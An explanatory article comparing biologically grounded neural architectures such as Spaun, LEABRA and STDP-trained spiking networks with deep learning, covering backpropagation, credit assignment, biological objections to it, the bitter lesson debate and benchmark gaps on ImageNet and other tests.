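# Why biologically grounded architectures fell behind deep learning

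## What was tried, and how large the gap is

A biologically grounded architecture is an artificial system whose designers try to match its neurons, circuits, learning rules or anatomy to what neuroscientists know of real brains. Deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's capable AI, resembles the brain much more loosely. It trains many-layered networks of very simple units on large amounts of data. Both approaches grew out of the same mathematical models of the neuron from the 1940s and 1950s. Deep learning now produces systems that carry out days of software engineering, while biologically grounded architectures have mostly produced systems that recognise digits, steer small robots or reproduce recordings from animals. Researchers disagree about why.

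### Neurons, networks and training

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses called spikes. It receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites. If the combined input pushes the cell's voltage past a threshold, a spike travels down its output fibre, called the axon. A synapse is the contact where one neuron passes its signal to the next. Synapses differ in strength, and most neuroscientists think that learning consists largely of changes in those strengths. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, carries out much of the brain's perception and planning.

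An artificial neuron keeps a little of this. It multiplies each input x by a number called a weight, w, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

In deep learning, a weight represents the strength of a synapse. Spikes, their timing and the shape of the cell are left out, and neuroscientists are still learning how much is lost as a result. Xinhua's *Chinese team reveals how brain neurons support flexible decision-making* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which single neurons compared information about a rule with information from the senses, and a unit that only adds up its inputs is a poor model of that comparison.

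An artificial network is many such units joined together, usually in layers, and training means adjusting the weights until the outputs are right. The hard part is credit assignment, which means finding which connections should change, and in which direction, to improve the final result. Deep learning almost always solves this with backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published in 1986. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* describes its two phases. The network first runs forward and produces an answer. The algorithm then works back from the output layer, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Training repeats both phases over many examples.

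Some neuroscientists objected at once that real neurons could not do this, because a neuron has no access to the strengths of distant synapses. Their alternative was the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. Hebb's rule is a local learning rule, which means it changes a connection using only signals available at that connection.

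### Four degrees of biological grounding

The systems that people have built can be set on a ladder, from a faint likeness to the brain up to a close one.

The least biologically grounded networks are only loosely inspired by neurons. Most of them descend from the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. Rosenblatt meant it as an account of how a brain might store information, but Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) point out in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* that it kept almost nothing of the timing or physics of real neurons. Today's deep networks are also in this group, though they have borrowed from the brain in ways their engineers don't always mention. In *The brain as a blueprint*, Etter (2025) traces the convolutional network, long the standard design for image recognition, to the layered feature detectors of the visual system. Etter also records a long history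 of failed attempts to put further principles from neuroscience into artificial models.

At the next level up, the designer copies the brain's division of labour. A good example is LEABRA, which the psychologist Randall O'Reilly introduced in 1996 to model human cognition. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), it has a sensory hierarchy at the back of the cortex and a frontal part that serves as working memory. A model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, controls what enters working memory and learns from reward.

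The third rung has spiking neurons and local learning rules. A common model neuron here, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, has a voltage V that changes over time:

τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + R·I

Input current I, scaled by the resistance R, raises the voltage V, which also leaks back towards its resting value E at a speed set by τ. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and V resets. The best-known local rule for such neurons is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which biologists have measured in living cells. The synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires within about 20 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if the order is reversed. To find out how well such a rule could work on its own, Peter Diehl and Matthew Cook used STDP in 2015 to train a network of 6,400 excitatory neurons on handwritten digits without labels.

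The most biologically detailed attempts are simulations of brain tissue. In 2015 Henry Markram's group published a model of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses, using many equations for every cell. The model was meant to let scientists run experiments on a computer that would otherwise require an animal.

Some systems fit more than one rung of the ladder. Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo presented in 2012, has 2.5 million spiking neurons arranged in about 20 brain areas, but the group calculated most of its connections in advance. The ladder also blurs together how lifelike a network is when it runs and how lifelike it is when it learns, a distinction that Al Mubasher and Awad insist on. Much of the confusion about what "brain-like" systems have achieved comes from mixing up the two. For example, a programmer can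 build a network of spiking neurons and then train it with a version of backpropagation.

### The size of the gap

The cleanest comparison holds the network fixed and changes only the learning rule. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (2026) does this on ImageNet, a standard test in which a system sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The network's first guess was right for 26.08% of the images when trained with SoftHebb, a purely Hebbian, and so local, rule, and for 58.84% when trained with backpropagation. Blind guessing would score 0.1%, so the network learned a good deal with SoftHebb, but it was less than half as accurate as with backpropagation. *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) reports a similar result, 25.70% on the full ImageNet test, for a method that gives each layer its own local objective.

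The gap is large for strictly local learning but much smaller for hybrids that, like backpropagation, also use a network-wide signal. Adding such a signal to the Hebbian rule raised its score on the first network to 53.71%.

A second comparison keeps the spiking neuron and changes the training. Diehl and Cook's network correctly identified 95% of the digits in MNIST, a collection of small, tidy images in ten classes. Al Mubasher and Awad compare it with QKFormer, a spiking network trained with an approximate form of backpropagation, which scores 85.65% on ImageNet. This comparison is less strict than the first, because the tests differ and QKFormer also borrows its layout from mainstream deep learning. But local rules already have trouble on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that is much easier than ImageNet. *NeuroTrain*, a survey of learning rules for spiking networks by Caviglia,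 Marostica and colleagues (2026), reports that networks trained by unsupervised STDP fall well behind gradient-trained ones on CIFAR-10 and work well only up to about five layers.

Video games provide a third example. Al Mubasher and Awad report that e-prop, a partly local learning rule, has trained spiking networks to play two Atari games, Pong and Fishing Derby, and nearly matched the standard gradient method. Caviglia and colleagues cite a spiking network trained with gradients that performed competitively on 17 Atari games.

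None of this conveys how far apart the two traditions now are in general ability. For breadth, the usual example of a biologically grounded system is still Spaun. It sees through a single eye and answers by writing with a simulated arm. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part II* (2021) lists its eight tasks:

- copying handwritten digits
- recognising them
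- choosing between three gambles with different payoffs
- recalling a list
- counting
- answering questions about a list
- rapid variable creation, a test of picking up a pattern from a few examples
- completing abstract patterns

Spaun can perform eight tasks in any order without changes to the model, which was unusual in 2012. *BioSpaun* (Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo, 2016), a paper by the model's makers, reports that it recognises handwritten digits with 94% accuracy.

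The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that model, a leading deep learning system of November 2026, scoring 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from many disciplines. The model scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines this score as the share of projects in which judges rate the system's work at least as good as the professional's. In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring rebuilt around a stone of a different cut, with photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Nobody has run Spaun on such a project, and it could not attempt one because it has no way to take in the brief.

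*SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) is the one apparent exception. It presents a spiking language model with five billion parameters that scores close to Qwen3-4B, a small conventional model, on most of the tests reported. But its developers made it by converting an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, and then training it a little further. Its language ability came largely from deep learning, so the model is evidence that a spiking network can support that ability, but very little evidence that a brain-like system can learn it.

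### Explaining the brain and building a capable machine

Many of these systems were built to explain the brain rather than to be capable AI, so it would be unfair to read all of this as a list of failures. A model built to explain the brain succeeds when it behaves as the brain does, including when it makes the same mistakes.

Eliasmith and colleagues replaced some of Spaun's simple neurons with far more detailed ones, and its accuracy at recognising digits stayed at 94%. From an engineering standpoint, this added a great deal of computation for no gain. They then simulated tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks the sodium channels neurons need in order to fire. With half the channels in one visual area blocked, the model still recognised digits almost as well as before; with 72% blocked, its accuracy fell to chance. The detailed neurons let the researchers trace a molecular change through to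 behaviour. That was the purpose of the experiment, since their main question was how brains control behaviour.

Work toward the same aim continues. Patel (2026), in *NeuroLoom*, offers software for building models of small cortical circuits and scores a pilot model by how closely it matches recordings from the visual cortex of mice. *Distinctive properties of biological neural networks and recent advances in bottom-up approaches* (2023) judges the detailed tissue simulations useful for virtual experiments but not directly applicable to AI, because they need a lot of computing resources and produce rather simple output.

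Other projects did promise capability. The idea is as old as the field. In 1948, Alan Turing considered building a thinking machine by replacing the parts of a living body with artificial ones. Jeff Hawkins co-founded Numenta in 2005 to build machine intelligence on the principles of the cortex. Its system, Hierarchical Temporal Memory, learns by local rules modelled on dendrites, and Al Mubasher and Awad describe its results as small-scale demonstrations. More recently, Li Guoqi, who leads the SpikingBrain team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said the hope was to build a new generation of general-purpose models from mechanisms closer to the brain's (Zhao, 2026, *一支青年团队的“非主流”探索*, "A young team's 'non-mainstream' exploration").

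Plenty of work falls in between. A team including Wolfgang Maass of Graz University of Technology has built a planner modelled on the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. It navigates a two-dimensional space and assembles block structures using little energy. The team stresses that it is not a replacement for large language models (Liu, 2026, *新AI模型将人脑高效工作逻辑提炼成算法*, "New AI model distils the brain's efficient working logic into an algorithm"). *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026), which presents a brain-plausible learning rule, states that top performance is not its only goal.

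Only systems that aimed at capability can have failed at it, so there are fewer failures than the popular account suggests. They include Numenta and anyone else who promised an intelligent machine built on brain principles and has not delivered one. The ImageNet results hold regardless of anyone's motives, because they measure what a learning rule can do.

### Six explanations

There are several proposed explanations for why attempts to build capable brain-like machines fell so far behind deep learning. One is that nobody had a learning algorithm that was both plausible for a brain and able to assign credit through many layers. Another is that builders fixed by hand, in advance, what deep learning leaves to training. A third is that brain-like systems never had enough computing power and data for a fair trial. Some critics say that fidelity to measured biology became a goal in itself and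 displaced capability. Others say that researchers split into communities with different tests and rewards, so few people were in a position to combine what each side knew. The most sweeping explanation is that copying the brain was the wrong aim from the start, much as copying feathers would have been for aircraft builders.

These explanations are compatible, and some of them reinforce each other. A group with no way to train a deep brain-like network would have had to set much of it by hand, and a bigger computer would not have helped much.

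## The view that a learning algorithm was missing

Most researchers who wanted to stay faithful to biology thought brains could not use backpropagation, and the rules they used instead could not effectively train the layers far from the output.

The best argument that a learning algorithm was missing comes from the brain. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) point out that people learn complex tasks that have little to do with human evolution, and infer that the brain has a powerful, general-purpose learning algorithm. In 2025, Etter still described the precise rule by which synapses change as unknown. Anyone copying the brain had to omit that rule or guess it.

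### Credit assignment with two connections

Whittington and Bogacz (2019), in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, give the example of a child learning to name letters. When the child says the wrong name, the fault may lie in visual areas, speech areas, the areas between them, or quite possibly all of them. A parent can supply the right name but can't tell the child which synapses to change.

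The smallest network with this problem has two connections in a row. An input x passes through a weight w₁ to a middle unit, and that unit's activity h passes through a second weight w₂ to the output y. For simplicity, each unit just passes on its input. Let x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2. The middle activity is then 0.5 and the output is 1. Suppose the right answer, called the target t, is 2. A common measure of the error, or loss, is half the squared difference:

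C = ½(y − t)² = ½(1 − 2)² = 0.5

Training needs the gradient of this loss for each weight, meaning how fast C changes as that weight increases. For the second weight it is the output error times the activity coming in:

∂C/∂w₂ = (y − t) · h = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5

The first weight affects the output only through the second, so its gradient includes w₂:

∂C/∂w₁ = (y − t) · w₂ · x = −1 × 2 × 1 = −2

Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight reduces the loss. The first weight has four times the effect of the second. Training moves each weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ rises to 0.7 and w₂ to 2.05, which raises the output from 1 to about 1.44.

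A plain Hebbian rule changes each weight in proportion to the product of the activity at its two ends. For the first weight that product is 1 × 0.5, so the same step size raises it from 0.5 to 0.55. The rule doesn't use the target, so this change helps only by chance when the target is 2. If the target were 0, backpropagation would reverse both gradients and lower both weights, but the Hebbian rule would still raise the first weight to 0.55, moving the output further from the target.

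The same arithmetic extends to layers of any width. Let hₗ₋₁ be the activities entering layer l, Wₗ the table of its weights, aₗ = Wₗhₗ₋₁ the summed inputs, and f the function each unit applies. Let δₗ be the error signal for the layer, meaning the gradient of C with respect to aₗ. The chain rule of calculus gives:

δₗ = f′(aₗ) ⊙ (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁)

∂C/∂Wₗ = δₗ hₗ₋₁ᵀ

The first line sends the errors of the layer above back through the weights that carried the signal forward, then scales the result for each unit by how sensitive that unit was to its input. (⊙ means multiplying unit by unit, and ᵀ means using the table of weights in the reverse direction.) The second line multiplies the error at the receiving end of each connection by the activity at the sending end. This is close to a Hebbian rule, with the receiving neuron's error in place of its activity, but it is hard for a brain to get the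 error to that neuron.

Backpropagation is very efficient on a computer. One backward pass computes the gradient for every weight, and it takes about as much computation as running the network forward. Testing the weights one at a time would take a separate run for each.

### The objections from biology

In *Competitive Learning* (1987), Grossberg compared backpropagation with more biological models and became one of its earliest critics. His main objection was what researchers now call weight transport. In the example, backpropagation multiplied the error by w₂ on its way to the first weight. In a brain, w₂ would be the strength of a synapse further downstream, which the earlier neuron has no access to. A second connection could carry the error back, but its strength would have to keep matching that of the forward connection as both changed. Whittington and Bogacz note that two-way connections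 are more common in the cortex than chance would predict, but that some pairs of neurons lack them, and that even if every pair had them, the strengths in the two directions would still have to be aligned.

Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and had since become a neuroscientist, complained in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989) that most of the new networks were "unrealistic in important respects". Quanta Magazine quotes him as saying of the learning rule that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation."

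Another objection is that backpropagation sends errors backwards without changing any unit's activity. In the example, the middle unit receives an error of −2 and its activity stays at 0.5. Known feedback connections in the brain instead act by changing how neurons fire. Bartunov and colleagues count this and weight transport as the two serious objections. In his 2014 slides *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, Hinton lists both among three "obvious reasons" why the brain cannot be doing backpropagation. The third is that neurons send spikes, whereas the algorithm uses continuous values.

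Errors can also be positive or negative, because an output can be too high or too low, but a neuron cannot fire a negative number of spikes. Under a rough principle called Dale's law, a neuron also either excites its targets or inhibits them, so it could not easily pass on a positive error and then a negative one. Bartunov and colleagues treat this as a weaker objection. Etter cites artificial networks that obey Dale's law and train as efficiently as ordinary ones, provided that inhibition keeps excitatory signals within a standard range.

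Finally, the algorithm runs its forward and backward phases separately. A brain has to keep responding to the world while it learns, and its neurons would need some signal to indicate which phase they were in.

These objections all apply to backpropagation taken literally, and researchers have since found ways around some of them. For example, feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random connections, and target propagation sends back desired activities instead of errors. Whether the brain does anything similar is still unclear. "I think we're still missing something," the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio told Quanta Magazine. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) reports that human brain responses diverge from the backward pass of a leading vision model, though brain scans cannot resolve learning signals at single synapses.

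### What brain modellers used instead

Hebbian rules were an obvious choice because biologists had seen something like them in living tissue. In *How Far Can You Go with Hebbian Learning*, McClelland describes experiments on slices of rat hippocampus. Researchers sent a burst of pulses down a bundle of fibres, strong enough to make the receiving neurons fire. Afterwards, weak pulses down the same fibres had a larger effect than before, and part of the increase could last as long as the slice survived.

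In its plain form, Hebb's rule is unstable. A stronger connection makes the receiving neuron more active, which strengthens the connection again. Modellers therefore add a correction. In one common version, with s for the sending neuron's activity, r for the receiving neuron's and ε for the step size, the change in a weight is:

Δw = ε · r · (s − w)

Whenever a unit is active, its weights drift towards the input pattern that activated it.

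Hebbian learning can build several layers of features without an error signal. McClelland recounts simulations from 1986 in which Ralph Linsker fed random activity into a stack of model cells with mostly short-range connections. A Hebbian rule produced cells that responded to a spot with a contrasting surround and, several layers further up, cells that responded to edges. Both kinds exist in the visual system. Hebbian learning cannot, however, favour the features that a particular task needs.

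Competitive learning has a similar limit. The units compete over each input, only the winner changes its weights, and each unit ends up at the centre of a cluster of similar inputs. This groups inputs by resemblance, which fails when inputs from different categories look alike. One person's handwritten 4 can look more like a 9 than like someone else's 4. McClelland writes that error-correcting rules are good at finding which similarities matter. A modeller can get some of the same benefit by adding the label to the input, as Rumelhart and David Zipser did in 1985, so that examples with the same label look more alike. They never thought competitive learning was the only principle a network would need.

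Grossberg instead complained that the categories formed by competitive learning can keep shifting as new inputs arrive. His adaptive resonance theory stabilises the categories with expectations that flow back down from them. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, says that such a system learns quickly without erasing old memories. That is attractive because standard deep networks struggle to add knowledge a little at a time. But protecting a category from change does not identify which early features would have made it better.

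Spike-timing rules such as STDP strengthen synapses whose spikes may have helped cause the receiving neuron to fire. This can make a neuron selective for inputs that arrive together. McClelland notes that researchers dispute how much STDP matters in a behaving animal, where spike times are highly variable. The timing of two spikes also carries no information about whether the animal then acted correctly.

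Some modellers did add that information by broadcasting a single reward or error signal to every synapse, much as the brain releases dopamine. Whittington and Bogacz report that learning in such models is slow and does not scale with network size. Every synapse receives the same signal, so the effect of any one synapse is hard to distinguish from the effects of all the others. In his slides, Hinton calls methods based on random trial changes inefficient and asks whether anyone really believes that evolution could not have found a better one.

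### How much the missing signal matters

In further results from *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction*, the purely Hebbian SoftHebb rule came within eight percentage points of backpropagation on two CIFAR datasets but fell almost 33 points behind on ImageNet. It scored 80.36% against backpropagation's 86.98% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 55.94% against 63.58% on a version with 100 classes. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) describes the same pattern for an earlier Hebbian method. That method was competitive on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, its top five guesses included the right label only 37% of the time.

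The network-wide signal that recovered most of the lost accuracy on ImageNet was the sign of the backpropagated gradient. The sign determined whether each connection strengthened or weakened, information the Hebbian rule lacked in the two-connection example. The Hebbian rule still set the size of the change. With this signal, a 50-layer network scored 73.14% on ImageNet, against 75.99% for full backpropagation, and even a 1,202-layer network could learn CIFAR-10.

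This strongly supports the missing-algorithm view, because the networks and the data were the same and only the learning rule differed. But it does not give brain modellers a usable rule, because the program had to run backpropagation through the whole network to find those signs. The Hebbian part also contributed, since a 20-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.72% to 63.22% when the researchers kept the sign but made every change the same size.

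### Whether an algorithm would have been enough

The history of deep learning fits this explanation less well. Backpropagation became popular in 1986, but the idea was older. In his 2024 mailing-list post *Some scientific history that I experienced*, Grossberg traces it to Shun-ichi Amari in 1967, Paul Werbos in 1974 and David Parker in 1982. If a learning algorithm had been all that was missing, deep networks should have pulled ahead by about 1990. But as late as 2007, a leading AI conference rejected a proposal for a workshop on them, and the workshop's organisers held it unofficially.

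According to Hinton's slides, researchers got much better results on handwritten digits in 2006 by first training a network one layer at a time, without labels. Each layer learned to reconstruct the activity of the layer below, and backpropagation then adjusted the whole network. In 2009 the same approach beat the best existing systems on a test of spoken sentences. Hinton explained that most of the information in the final weights came from modelling the inputs, and that the labels only slightly modified the features. So twenty years after its publication, backpropagation still worked much better when another procedure had prepared the network. The field accepted it only around 2012, when a network trained with it on a very large set of images won the ImageNet competition.

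O'Reilly's LEABRA is harder for this view to explain, because it was biologically grounded and did learn from errors. Backpropagation changes an output weight in proportion to x(t − y), where x is here the activity entering that weight, t is the right answer and y is the network's own answer. This equals xt − xy, and each term is a Hebbian product of the activity at the two ends of the connection. A network can therefore run twice on each example. It first settles on y and weakens connections between co-active units. Then the trainer imposes t on the output, and the network strengthens connections between co-active units. For the output weights, the net change is the one backpropagation would have made. Feedback connections carry the influence of the right answer to earlier layers, where the same two steps approximate backpropagation. The error is a difference in activity between two moments,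 so it needs no separate pathway. The method still needs a signal to mark the two phases, and Whittington and Bogacz say it is unclear whether the brain has one, though brain rhythms might serve.

O'Reilly (1996), in *The LEABRA Model of Neural Interactions and Learning in the Neocortex*, combined error-driven learning with a Hebbian rule and with inhibition that limited how many units were active. He added the rule and the inhibition because error-driven learning alone coped badly with unfamiliar inputs in networks with two-way connections. He reported that LEABRA learned rapidly in networks with many hidden layers (those between the input and the output), but his tests were small. They included recognising digits, working out relationships in family trees and identifying combinations of lines.

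At least one biologically grounded project therefore had a way to train many layers in 1996, and it did not lead to a capable machine. Defenders of the missing-algorithm view can reply that the method was too slow to be the algorithm they mean. The network must settle into a stable state twice per example, and Bartunov and colleagues doubt that any settling process is fast enough for a brain that must act in real time. But networks trained with ordinary backpropagation were also small in 1996, and they later became far more capable with the same basic algorithm. Effective credit assignment looks necessary for a capable brain-like system, but for more than two decades it was not sufficient even for deep learning.

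## The view that too much was designed by hand

Many brain modellers had no rule that could train a deep network, so they chose the modules, what each one should represent and often the connection strengths by hand. On this view, those choices limited what the finished system could do, however closely it matched the brain.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known version of the general argument is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Looking back over 70 years of AI, he observes that researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems, which always helps at first but later stops helping and even hinders progress. He says the breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, putting more computation into search or learning.

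His explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but too slowly to notice within one research project. During the project, the available computation seems fixed, so adding knowledge is the obvious way to improve a method. A few years later, far more computation is available, and the methods that can use it outperform the others. Researchers could in principle both add knowledge and develop methods that use more computation, but work on one takes time from the other, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

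Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning then used even less human knowledge. Sutton concludes that developers should build in only the methods a system needs to discover the world's complexity for itself.

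None of these cases is a brain model. Sutton was criticising people who built systems to work the way they thought their own minds worked, which is different from copying a measured circuit. But a map of brain areas doesn't show what each area computes. Brain modellers usually had to supply that from theory, and to that extent his criticism applies to them too.

### Building Spaun

Spaun, the spiking model from Waterloo, is a good case study because its makers published their method in detail. In *How to build a brain*, Eliasmith (2023) compares part of that method to a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into machine instructions. The designer supplies a function and gets back a network of spiking neurons that approximates it.

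The designer first decides that a group of neurons will represent a vector x, meaning a list of numbers that might stand for a digit or a position of the arm. Each neuron i has a preferred direction eᵢ, chosen at random, and fires most strongly when x points that way. Gosmann and Eliasmith (2016), in *Optimizing Semantic Pointer Representations for Symbol-Like Processing in Spiking Neural Networks*, give its activity as:

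aᵢ(x) = G[αᵢ(eᵢ · x) + Jᵢ]

The product eᵢ · x measures how well x matches the preferred direction, αᵢ is the neuron's sensitivity, Jᵢ is a constant background current, and G converts the total current into a firing rate.

The designer then chooses the function f(x) that the group should compute. A program picks Q sample values of x and looks for a decoding weight dᵢ for each neuron, so that the weighted sum of the activities comes as close as possible to f. "Close" here means the smallest total squared error:

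minimise Σ_q ‖f(x_q) − Σᵢ aᵢ(x_q) dᵢ‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and one matrix calculation solves it:

D = (AAᵀ + λI)⁻¹ A F

A is the table of activities, with a row for each neuron and a column for each sample. F lists the desired outputs f(x_q), one row per sample, and D lists the resulting decoding weights, one row per neuron. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the weights from becoming very large. The strength of the connection from neuron j in this group to neuron k in the next is then:

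w_kj = αₖ(eₖ · dⱼ)

Two neurons can represent a number x. The first fires at rate x when x is positive, the second fires at rate −x when x is negative, and each is otherwise silent. Decoding their firing rates with weights of 1 and −1 gives x, while weights of 1 and 1 give the absolute value of x. The designer decides which function the same two neurons compute by choosing the weights.

This avoids the credit assignment problem. The designer specifies a target for every group, so the program can solve for each set of connections separately, without sending an error back from the output. These hand-specified targets also explain why more data would not make such a network more capable. The sample values usually come at random from a range the designer picks, rather than from experience of a task. More samples make the network's approximation of f more accurate, but the procedure never tests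 whether another function would work better.

The designers also wrote the rules that control the flow of information. *Spaun* (Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith, 2012) describes a slightly smaller version of the model, with 2,341,212 neurons and six tasks. Recognising a digit takes four rules. One of them sends the contents of working memory to the motor system if the image is a question mark and the current task is number 1. The team turned each rule into a function, solved for the connections in the same way, and placed them in a model of the basal ganglia and connected structures.

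Vision was different because nobody could write down the right function for compressing an image of 28 by 28 pixels into 50 numbers, as Spaun has to do. For the part of Spaun that handles real handwriting, Stewart and colleagues therefore used deep learning. They adapted one of Hinton's deep belief networks, which use the layer-by-layer training described earlier. The documentation for the lab's digit-recognition model, quoted by Gu (2015) in *About the model "RBM Deep Belief Network for Visual Digit Recognition"*, describes training such a network on MNIST and then converting it to spiking neurons.

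### What Spaun could not learn

Spaun did well as a model of human behaviour. In *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, Eliasmith and colleagues (2012) compared it with people on pattern-completion problems based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test. Spaun's score, adjusted to make the tests comparable, was 88%, and the human average was 89%. Like people, Spaun remembered the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. When it added two numbers by counting silently, each step took about 419 milliseconds, within the human range.

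Spaun's connections change in only one of its eight tasks, in which it chooses among three gambles. In the pattern tasks, it infers a rule from examples and holds it in working memory, using operations that the designers provided. Eliasmith and colleagues list being "unable to learn completely new tasks" among its limitations.

Copying a digit in the style of the original shows how a new task required work by hand. The team took five examples of each digit and defined a sequence of arm movements to draw each example. They then solved for connections that mapped the visual vector to the movements, and added a rule to switch those connections on. More handwriting examples would not have produced any of this without a designer.

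The later Spaun 2.0 has about 6.6 million neurons and performs 12 tasks. Choo describes three extensions in *Spaun 2.0*: an arm that adapts to unfamiliar forces, vision for full-colour images, and the ability to follow general instructions. The last loosens the limit, because a user can ask the model to find a pattern such as "add two" in some numbers and then apply it to a new list, without anyone rebuilding the network. But the instructions can only combine operations the model already has.

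Spaun's designers answered the charge of hand-design by writing that a biologically plausible rule could have learned the connections, but that calculating them was more efficient. They also argued that creating a model through training would not explain how a brain keeps learning while it is in use. These arguments defend the calculated weights well, but the choice of functions less well, because a learning rule that had to reach the same functions would produce much the same network more slowly.

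Nobody has compared Spaun with an otherwise identical model that learned its own functions, so we don't know how much designing them by hand hurt its performance. Hand-design also can't explain every biologically grounded system that fell behind, because both LEABRA and Diehl and Cook's network learned their connections.

### Innate structure in animals

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador defends built-in structure in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) by pointing to animals. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by another species still dig the kind their biological parents dig. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from a clever learning algorithm. If he is right, the missing algorithm matters less than the previous section's argument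 suggests, at least for animals that learn little.

The genome cannot hold a full wiring diagram of a large brain. Zador estimates that a human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so the full diagram would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters at two bits each, so it could store less than one part in 500,000 of that. It must contain compact rules for growing the wiring. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suggests that it favours general-purpose circuits over ones that fit only one problem.

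*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on artificial networks. A small "genomic" network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so it can generate all the weights of a much larger network. The team trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small one to the resulting weights, used it to generate new starting weights for the large one, and repeated the process.

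On MNIST, a genomic network generated the starting weights for a network 322 times its size, which reached 94% accuracy before any further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. On CIFAR-10, with 92-fold compression, the accuracies were 76% and 89%. The generated networks started out better but did not learn faster from there. Starting weights derived from MNIST slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing, but those derived from CIFAR-10 helped with photographs of house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did.

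These experiments support Zador's claim that a compact code can carry useful innate ability. They don't support designing that ability by hand, because everything in the code came from training. Zador describes evolution as an outer loop of optimisation and learning during an animal's life as the inner loop. Evolution in this sense is a very long search, which a modeller replaces with guesswork when writing Spaun's rules by hand. Search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends.

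### Human design inside deep learning

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*, objecting that deep learning has only moved the human effort somewhere else. People design the network's layout and training procedure, and they label the data. He gives the example of a network that misread a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Humans don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in different lighting. To Brooks, teaching the network this through millions of labelled pictures builds in knowledge just as much as designing a stage that corrects for lighting does.

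His clearest example is the convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Connecting each of 784 pixels to each of 784 units would take 614,656 separate weights, but a convolution with a 3-by-3 window needs nine. The designer has built in the assumption that a useful feature can appear anywhere. Sutton allows for this in his essay, noting that modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". The two men agree that these assumptions are built in, but disagree about how large a concession that is.

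People also designed attention, the central operation in transformers, by hand. For each word in a passage, the network scores how relevant every other word is and takes in information from each in proportion to its score. Training determines which words score highly. Spaun's basal ganglia also direct information between parts of the model, but Spaun's designers decided what would go where.

Brooks's point about labels has lost some force, since language models learn mostly from text that nobody labelled for the purpose. But the text is a record of human knowledge, and Sutton has since criticised language models for relying on it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*), he said that they use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would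 be another instance of the bitter lesson. Patel replied that imitating people could give a model a sensible starting point for learning from experience, and that models trained this way had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to calculation than to learning how the world works. He conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful, but said that in practice it always had been.

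Sutton was also less absolute about the lesson than many who cite it, calling it an observation about one period of history that need not hold for the next 70 years. When Patel asked why some networks generalise well to new situations, Sutton credited the researchers who had adjusted them until they did. Brooks had told him something similar in 2019.

So the amount of human input does not separate the successes from the failures. Language models take in an enormous amount of human input as text, and they improve with more of it because training determines what they learn from it. Convolution and attention restrict how a network can combine information, but training determines which information matters. The built-in structure that has aged badly specifies the content in advance, as with hand-made visual features, chess heuristics and most of Spaun's functions. But leaving the content to training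 does not guarantee success, as LEABRA shows. Wiring copied from a real connectome is harder to classify, because evolution produced it but the modeller still has to decide what to train.

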